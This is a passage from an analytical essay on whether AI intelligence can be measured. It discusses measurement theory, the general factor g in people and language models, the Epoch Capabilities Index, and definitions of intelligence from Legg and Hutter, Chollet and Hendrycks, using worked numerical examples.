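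People who predict an "intelligence explosion" therefore need more than a ranking of minds if they mean that intelligence itself will grow exponentially. They could avoid the problem by predicting that AI systems will design better successors at ever shorter intervals, say after twelve months, then six, then three. Months are real amounts, so this claim does not depend on how intelligence is scaled. It is also a weaker claim, because the intervals could shrink even if each improvement were trivial.

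Altman's logarithmic relation between computing power and intelligence has the same problem, though only in its measure of intelligence. Computing power comes in amounts, but scoring the models differently could turn the curve into a straight line.

### Thermometers and earthquakes

Scientists who used early thermometers were in a similar position to the three researchers. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out that different fluids expand at different rates when heated, so two thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. A room that warms steadily as measured by one thermometer may warm unevenly as measured by the other. Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expanded more evenly until scientists chose one as the standard.

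People found thermometers useful long before they had a good theory of temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how the instruments and the theory improved each other, a process he calls epistemic iteration. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, gives the example of the thermoscope, an early instrument that responded to air pressure as well as temperature.

This history poses a problem for Michell's view that the scientific task comes first. Larroulet Philippi argues in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that no single test proved that temperature was a quantity. Scientists assumed that it was, made predictions from that assumption, and grew more confident in it over centuries as the predictions turned out approximately right. Michell has replied that success in measuring temperature does not mean that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity.

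Akbay doubts that intelligence testing is developing as the thermometer did. The most popular IQ tests have hardly changed in content or format for a century, and psychologists have mostly checked them against other tests. In Akbay's view, psychologists lack a theory that could show when a test is wrong. The history of the thermometer is therefore a good reason to tolerate rough scores for AI models at an early stage, but it gives little reason to assume that those scores will one day become measurements.

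Michell later went further and argued that abilities are ordinal by nature. Moving from easy mathematics questions to moderately difficult ones takes different knowledge and skills than moving from those to very difficult ones. If the two steps are of different kinds, it makes no sense to ask which is larger.

Larroulet Philippi answers that this argument would often rule out even a ranking. If mathematical ability is just the set of problems a student can solve, it gives only a partial order when two students each solve problems that the other can't. Psychologists can instead treat ability as a hidden cause of performance and look for evidence that the cause comes in amounts.

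Larroulet Philippi uses the measurement of earthquakes as a model for such work. Older scales graded an earthquake by a mixture of effects, such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Charles Richter defined an earthquake's magnitude by the largest swing it produced on a particular type of seismometer, after correcting for distance. His definition would have failed if instruments in different places had given the same earthquake different magnitudes. Later research exposed problems with the definition, which led seismologists to build better scales.

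Researchers could hold AI scores to a similar standard by checking whether a model gets the same ability score from easy questions as from hard ones. Larroulet Philippi mentions a programme for measuring reading ability that allows this check on people, but regards such programmes as rare, so most of the work of showing that the mind can be measured remains to be done.

### How a ranking can reveal amounts

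In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, a way to look for additive structure without joining objects together. It applies when two attributes jointly affect a third, as temperature and pressure affect the volume of a gas. If the two attributes are amounts that add up, only some rankings of the results are possible.

For AI, the two attributes could be a model's ability and the easiness of the questions, and the result could be the share of questions it answers correctly. Here are invented scores for three models:

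| Model | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Every column ranks the models in the same order, with C first and A last. It looks as though C simply has more ability than B, and B more than A. To test this, let A, B and C stand for the models' abilities and *h*, *m* and *e* for the easiness of the hard, medium and easy questions. If a higher total of ability and easiness always gives a higher score, two of the comparisons in the table tell us that:

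B + *h* > A + *m*, because 30% is more than 20%

C + *m* > B + *e*, because 80% is more than 70%

Adding the two lines gives B + C + *h* + *m* > A + B + *m* + *e*. B and *m* cancel, which leaves C + *h* > A + *e*. Model C should therefore do better on the hard questions than model A does on the easy ones. But C scores 50% and A scores 60%, so no amounts of ability and easiness can produce this table. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation.

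The table would have passed if C had scored 65% on the hard questions. We could then assign abilities of 0, 2 and 5.5 to the three models and easiness values of 0, 1 and 4 to the three sets of questions. Adding each model's ability to each set's easiness would give nine totals in the same order as the nine scores. The test uses only the order of the percentages, so rescaling them without changing that order doesn't affect the result. A ranking of nine scores can therefore contain information about amounts that a ranking of three models lacks.

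Model C's ability could also be 5.2, so 0, 2 and 5.5 are not the only numbers that fit. A larger table would narrow the range of numbers that do. If enough finely spaced models and question sets passed this test and a few others, only the unit and the zero would remain arbitrary, so ability would have an interval scale.

Real scores also vary by chance, so a few lucky guesses could make a table fail or pass. For this reason, Borsboom and Mellenbergh, in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), defend item response models, which predict a person's chance of answering each question correctly. They argue that the simplest of these is a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error, and that researchers routinely reject models that don't fit the data. They concede that a good fit supports several assumptions together and never tests additive structure alone. Michell was not persuaded,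 and complained in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that the usual courses on psychological testing leave out conjoint measurement.

Even a clear pass would show only that the ability to answer those kinds of questions behaves like an amount. Intelligence in general might still be a collection of such abilities with no common scale.

### Predicting without amounts

Many defenders of intelligence tests say the tests need only predict something useful, such as success at school. Stevens similarly defended averaging ordinal scores, which he admitted was improper but often fruitful. Michell accepts that a test can usefully predict success in a training course. He adds that calling the test a measurement of ability does not answer the scientific question of why it predicts success.

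A forecaster may not need to know whether intelligence is an amount or only a ranking. Suppose that models with a score of 3 can usually finish a programming job that takes a person a day, and models with a score of 4 can finish one that takes a week. If someone changes the scores to 4 and 8, the forecaster can match the new scores to the same jobs and make the same predictions. These predictions need no additive structure, because the scores are only labels that link one set of observations to another.

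The difficulty returns when the forecast goes beyond existing models. No model has yet scored 5, so the forecaster has to guess what such a model could do and when it will arrive, and both guesses depend on how the scale spaces the models. If a straight line on one scale keeps predicting what later models can do, that scale is worth using, as mercury thermometers were before anyone could justify them. Such a record is the best defence of these forecasts, including those that extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, although success within one range doesn't guarantee success outside it.

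### How much of the abacus objection depends on this

Michell's argument weakens the case for growth curves of intelligence much more than it strengthens the abacus objection. Intelligence could be an amount and still stop increasing, as height does. If it is only a ranking, scaling might still produce systems that rank higher and higher until one of them is general. The abacus objection depends on what scaling does to a model, and we can't infer that from whether intelligence is an amount or a ranking.

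Some critics also treat intelligence as an amount. Dreyfus's man in the tree is twenty metres closer to the moon, and metres have a ratio scale. Critics who report diminishing returns in intelligence are comparing the sizes of gains, as are their opponents who report exponential growth. Larson's claim that narrow successes bring general intelligence no closer also needs some account of distance. A critic who agrees with Brock should avoid such claims, or restate them using something that comes in amounts, such as the cost of each new success.

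Michell's later argument that abilities are ordinal by nature is more useful to critics. If hard mathematics takes different skills from easy mathematics, not just more of the same skill, then general intelligence might well differ in kind from a narrow capability. But this also counts against the premise that scaling only enlarges what a system already does. AI models have gone from school arithmetic to open research problems in a few years. If Michell is right about mathematical ability, they must have gained new kinds of skill along the way, and to whatever extent scaling was responsible, it did more than enlarge the skills they already had.

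## Whether one general factor runs through abilities, in people and in AI models

People who do well on one mental test usually do better than average on others, even if the tests take different skills. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, after comparing pupils' performance in subjects such as classics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. He concluded that a single general ability, now written *g*, contributes to all of them. If AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, calling one model "more intelligent" than another can refer to a real pattern. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what causes the pattern in people.

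### How to get *g* from a table of correlations

Spearman treated each mark as the sum of a general ability, a specific ability for that subject, and chance. He assumed that the specific abilities were unrelated, so only the general ability could make marks in different subjects correlate. Here are some invented correlations:

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
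| French | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Pitch | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

On Spearman's theory, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. We can therefore calculate the loadings from the correlations. If we multiply 0.72 by 0.63 and divide by 0.56, the loadings for French and mathematics cancel, which leaves the square of the loading for classics. That square is 0.81, so the loading for classics is 0.9. Dividing the rest of the top row by 0.9 gives 0.8 for French, 0.7 for mathematics and 0.6 for pitch.

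We can check the theory against the two correlations we have not yet used, those of pitch with French and with mathematics. It predicts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and both match the table. Real marks could fail this check, so Spearman's theory was testable. His own data roughly fit, but larger collections of tests did not, because some tests correlated more closely than *g* could explain. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors. John Carroll's 1993 hierarchy has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

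The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor explains. In the table, *g* explains 81% of the variance in classics and 36% in pitch.

Many studies of AI use a related method called principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences among the test-takers. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, it explains this share of the total variance:

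(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in scores. Its share is still 25% if the tests are unrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for people at 40% to 60%.

### Half of a thousand small abilities

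From 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that such a table can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. A person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests share about 250 abilities, half of what goes into each, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. But with ten tests, each ability has a 1 in 1,024 chance of contributing to all ten, so only about one of the 1,000 would.

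Tests can also draw on different shares of the abilities. If one test uses a share *p* and another uses *q*, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). If classics uses 81% of the abilities, French 64%, mathematics 49% and pitch 36%, then classics and French correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and the other pairs also match the table above. Spearman's check therefore can't distinguish his theory from Thomson's.

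Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, sides with Spearman. He argues that an ability which can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely divided *g* into a thousand parts. Thomson also didn't explain why one test should draw on more of the mind than another. Tredoux is right that the two theories are mathematically very close, but this means the correlations can't favour either theory, including Spearman's.

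If *g* is one thing, such as the efficiency of the brain, improving it should raise every score, but if Thomson is right, improving one of the thousand abilities would slightly raise scores on about half the tests and leave the rest unchanged.

### A statistical myth?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi revived Thomson's argument in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He points out that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, the algebra guarantees a general factor. To show that this factor need not reflect a common cause, he filled tables for five imaginary tests with random positive correlations. A single factor still described 47% of the variance on average.

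Shalizi also simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests. Only three of the abilities contributed to every test. One factor still described 48% of the variance in scores, and the data passed a standard check for having a single factor. The average share over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%.

Shalizi's example from outside psychology is measurements of different cars. Price, engine size, weight and length tend to rise together, and the leading factor roughly describes how big a car is. This factor is a useful summary, but no single part of a car produces its size. Shalizi does not claim to have disproved *g*. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of it.

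He adds that psychologists choose intelligence tests partly because they correlate with existing ones, so they partly create the general factor themselves. This is the weakest part of his case. In a reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blogger lists tests whose designers were trying to avoid *g*. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test treated *g* as a statistical artefact, yet all of its 29 parts correlated positively. Researchers also gave twins and their relatives 42 tests from three unrelated sets, and all 861 pairs of tests correlated positively. Even the tasks that Jean Piaget invented to study stages of childhood, not to rank children, have a strong general factor.

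The blogger also notes that the *g* factors from the three sets of tests in the twin study were statistically indistinguishable, and argues that Thomson's model predicts different ones. But the version with a thousand abilities predicts nearly what the researchers found. If each set contains 14 tests and each test draws on half of the abilities, people's totals on two sets correlate at 14/15, or about 0.93, because the tests in each set together draw on nearly all of the abilities. The reply therefore shows that the positive correlations are real and need an explanation, but not that a single cause explains them.

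Another explanation is that abilities strengthen one another as children grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges vocabulary. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this theory, called mutualism, in 2006. In a simple version with two skills, each child has a natural level for each skill, and these levels are uncorrelated across children. Each skill ends up at its natural level plus a quarter of the other skill's final level. The final levels then correlate at about 0.47 across many children, even though the model includes no general ability.

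### One factor across 39 models

Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers stop using old benchmarks and many new ones did not exist when the early models came out. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variance in these scores.

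He then left out the science benchmark and divided the models by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He thinks it peaked when every laboratory was building bigger models of the same type, and fell when laboratories began to specialize and to train models that reason at length before answering.

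The shares of variance add little to the correlations beside them, since the formula above gives 92.5% for four tests with an average correlation of 0.90. The drop to 64% is based on only four models, which is too few to test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to destroy any real correlations, the leading component still explained more than 64% of the variance in about one run in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models.

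Epoch AI points out a different problem with comparing old and new models, which is that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and this pushes correlations up. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All the correlations remained positive, and one component still explained 77% of the variance across the 19 models. This is the most useful figure in his paper because it uses far more models than the figures for single periods and doesn't simply reflect newer models being better.

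On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in design. Another possible cause is that the tests had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, and when many models are near the top of a test, small chance differences in score can determine their ranking.

Krakauer also looked for specialization beneath the general factor by removing the leading component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative. He concludes that gains in one area come at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. If we subtract a model's average from each of its five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. With five benchmarks of equal weight and similar spread,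 the remainders must have an average correlation of −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

Scores on competition mathematics benchmarks still correlated positively with scores on graduate science, as did school arithmetic with programming, while arithmetic and science correlated negatively. This pattern may reflect a real difference between types of model, but only the general factor passed Krakauer's own test for chance.

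### Larger studies

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed many more models, 591 in all, on 12 benchmarks. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75%. It attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to test the same thing. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one factor also explained 75% of the variance across eight tests of Danish, and questions from Danish citizenship tests were the best guide to a model's other scores.

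Burnell and colleagues reached a different result in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports, in its summary of the study, that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A researcher could therefore extract a general factor from them, as Carroll did for people. Whether a study reports one factor or several depends partly on which level of the hierarchy the researchers describe.

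These results partly settle the dispute between Scott Alexander, who defended the word "intelligence" because abilities correlate, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expected the human pattern to be a poor guide to AI. In the models tested so far, abilities correlate at least as closely as they do in people. But the common factor need not be the same ability in both. Ilić and Gignac suggest calling the factor in models general achievement instead of general intelligence, since a model might do well on many tests because its training covered the material for all of them.

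*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) makes a similar point. People don't consider an adult unintelligent for failing questions on an unfamiliar subject. But a benchmark score reflects both a model's capacity and its exposure to the material, and outsiders usually can't separate the two because they don't know what was in the training data.

### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

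The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the common factor to compare AI models that were tested on different benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale that covers both. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

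Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

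Two benchmarks can be compared when the same model has taken both. Suppose model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, A's capability is ten points above the old benchmark's difficulty and ten points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If model B has taken only the new benchmark and scored 50%, it is ten points more capable than A, and we can predict a score of about 88% on the old benchmark. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

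The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, meaning a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a good fit would not by itself show that intelligence has additive structure.

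Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues noted was above the earlier trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Lee had put Astra at 166, but Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without retesting. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, Astra should score 50%, and Fable 5.2 should score about 60% if the slope is 0.08 and about 74% if it is 0.21.

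### A second dimension called "Claudiness"

The method would produce an index from almost any set of scores, so getting one does not show that a single scale is enough. Epoch AI therefore checked how well the index reproduces the scores on individual benchmarks, and found a close match. It also ran a principal component analysis, described in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The leading component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The next component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

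Models with high scores on that next component were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst could not name this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

The finding is tentative because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores before running the analysis. But a difference in style between two companies is easy to believe, since Anthropic has focused on agents that write code.

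### Does the index track the logarithm of computing power?

Some people who study these scores argue that the index roughly measures the logarithm of computing power. As developers use more computing power, scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If we plot scores against the logarithm of computing power, the curves are roughly symmetrical and have similar widths on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's formula gives a curve of the same shape for scores against capability. Capability may therefore be the logarithm of computing power in different units, much as Altman's formula implies.

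Suppose that ten times the computing power adds ten points to the index. By the formula, each tenfold increase then multiplies a model's odds of success by e^(10*α*), which is about 2.2 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 8.2 on one with a slope of 0.21. A model that scored 50% would rise to 69% on the first benchmark and 89% on the second.

Epoch AI reports that general capability correlates strongly with the computing power used in training. This is a real finding, because Epoch AI does not use computing power to calculate the index. But capability also correlates strongly with release date, and developers have improved their data and training methods over the same years. Model size alone predicts general capability much less well. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor, with diminishing returns.

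Supporters of the argument usually mean "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. This makes the fit less impressive, because researchers often estimate how much algorithms have improved from how much better models perform with the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, bases one such estimate on the capability scores themselves. If a model scores higher than its computing power predicts, we can always say that it had more effective computing power. The argument could be proved wrong only if someone measured the improvement in algorithms independently of the scores.

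The shape of the curves is also weak evidence. Designers choose how many easy and hard questions to put in a benchmark, and scores must fall between 0% and 100%, so some kind of S-shaped curve is almost inevitable.

### Differences between models and the workings of one model

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. The deep world resembles Spearman's view. The contingent world is closer to Thomson's, except that the abilities improve together because the same company funds work on all of them.

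Differences in budget can make skills correlate even if improving one skill never helps another. Rich households tend to have better cars, kitchens and televisions than poor ones, although a better car doesn't improve the kitchen. Suppose that a developer's budget accounts for half the variance in each of a model's skills, and luck specific to that skill accounts for the other half. Any two skills then correlate at 0.5 across models. Shared training data could have a similar effect, because a developer who collects more of the web gets more law, chemistry and French text at once.

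The Claudiness result is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents does not seem to have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also suggests the contingent world. But early language models beat many specialized programs after learning only to predict ordinary web text, which fits the deep world better.

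In both worlds, the factor describes differences between models, which may reveal little about how any one model works. If twenty computers had the same programs for chess, translation and photo editing and differed only in processor speed, the faster ones would do better on every timed test, and one factor would explain nearly all the variance. The three programs might still have no code in common.

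An analyst might also find no general factor even if every model had the same general reasoning mechanism, working equally well in each. That mechanism could not explain any differences between the models, which would come instead from training on particular subjects. So the strength of a general factor does not establish whether a model has one general ability.

A factor is also only as general as the tests used to find it. Abacuses with more rods can handle larger sums, differences and products, so scores on those three tasks would correlate almost perfectly across abacuses of different lengths. The scores would yield a general factor of abacus ability, but that factor would not be evidence against the abacus objection. AI benchmarks cover a far wider range of tasks, and Epoch AI found that scores correlate nearly as strongly between categories such as mathematics and coding (a median of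 0.68) as within them (0.79). But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and the two models that top the index still fell short when Hong tested them on real work.

Some researchers prefer a profile of abilities to the single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, which the researchers applied to 63 tasks and 15 language models. By comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities, they can predict how the model will do on new examples, including unfamiliar kinds. The comparison could also help explain why a model failed, which a score of 174 can't do.

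Epoch AI suggests finding out whether the general factor is deep or contingent by testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared for, and seeing whether the scores still follow the index. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for it. A more direct method is to train one model further on a single kind of task and see which of its other scores change.

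## Definitions of intelligence that produce a number

A general factor depends on which tests researchers have given. Several researchers have instead defined intelligence first and then derived a number from the definition. All of them had to leave something for people to choose, and that choice can determine which system scores higher.

### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reduces a long list of psychologists' definitions of intelligence to one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Here an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. Always guessing one head wins half the time if the coins are fair,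 but if they are biased, a more intelligent agent notices the bias and changes its guess.

Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Σ runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

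The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, because the simplest rule is to add 2 each time. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

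*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. The argument from Occam's razor has a gap, because a preference for simple explanations does not obviously make success in simple environments more important.

Suppose the measure covers only two environments, a button game and chess. In the button game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. This game takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. Chess takes 10 bits, so its weight is 1/1024. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A chess program earns the full reward of 1 at chess, but in the button game it keeps pressing the same button and earns nothing. A simple learner earns 0.8 in the button game and 0.1 at chess. The learner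 scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.1, while the chess program scores 1/1024, or about 0.001.

Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on the real Deep Blue, ranking it below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have produced rewards, since even that agent can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

An ordinary abacus takes no actions, so it would earn rewards only in environments that reward doing nothing. An abacus with a program like Lambek's could also earn them in environments where the task is arithmetic. Extra rods would let it do longer sums, but the total weight of the arithmetic environments limits how much it could gain this way. The abacus objection therefore holds for abacuses under this definition.

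Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical test that comes close to Υ.

### A machine on which doing nothing is brilliant

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to specify a reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other with the help of a translator program, so changing the machine changes each K by a limited number of bits. But every bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose the new machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits and the button game takes 9:

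| Reference machine | Weight of button game | Weight of chess | Learner's score | Chess program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/8 | 1/1024 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Chess built in | 1/512 | 1/4 | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The chess program is now about nine times as intelligent as the learner, although neither has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could alter rankings, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any agent a computer could run is almost maximally intelligent under some choice of reference machine. For an agent that does nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something, and then never gives reward again. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program,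 and therefore most of the weight, so the agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the intelligence measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. If the machines differ, its score can fall almost to the minimum. The choice of machine also sets how much weight each environment gets. If one environment has a weight of 0.999, and an agent's first action there brings either full reward forever or none at all, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action.

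Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one, which we would need to rule the unnatural ones out. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

The proof concerns the worst case. It does not show that switching between ordinary programming languages would change how Deep Blue ranks against a simple learner, and Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But they had also described their measure as free of subjective criteria, and the proof contradicts that claim. Hutter himself now had to call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

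### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all, because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

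Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures prior knowledge, experience and generalization difficulty as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. If the system fails to absorb some of it, that information counts again the next time it appears. Generalization difficulty is the share that the system still has to work out, given its prior knowledge and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

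Here are three invented systems that all end up with a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1:

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed expert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed expert had the whole solution from the start, so it never had to generalize. Its contribution would be zero even if it were better at the task than any human. A system that had practised every situation in the test would also get zero, because nothing would be new to it. Chollet compares a finished program to the paper on which someone has written a proof, because the intelligence was in the process that produced the program.

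Of these definitions, Chollet's is the closest to the abacus objection. An abacus learns nothing, so under his definition it scores zero however many rods it has. A larger training set also lowers a model's score unless the extra data improves its skill at new tasks enough to compensate.

A chatbot's score under Chollet's definition depends on what we count as the system. Chollet treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as its output. But a trained chatbot can pick up an unfamiliar task from instructions and a few examples, so we could also treat the chatbot as the system and everything from its training as prior knowledge.

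People also have to choose the range of tasks, the value of each, and the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet says that preferring one range of tasks to another is entirely subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, do much worse in three, and cannot do it in four. He therefore recommends using tasks that people can do, and designed a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, that need only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

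Chollet rightly does not present this as the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to it. If two interpreters are equally fluent, the one who learned faster may be more gifted, but a client has no reason to prefer her. Chollet's measure is much more useful for judging how a system will cope with new tasks than for choosing a system to do known ones.

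### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with earlier work on human intelligence. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd contrasts this list with DeepMind's vaguer 2023 definition, which required ability at a wide range of tasks.

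There are ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
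| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

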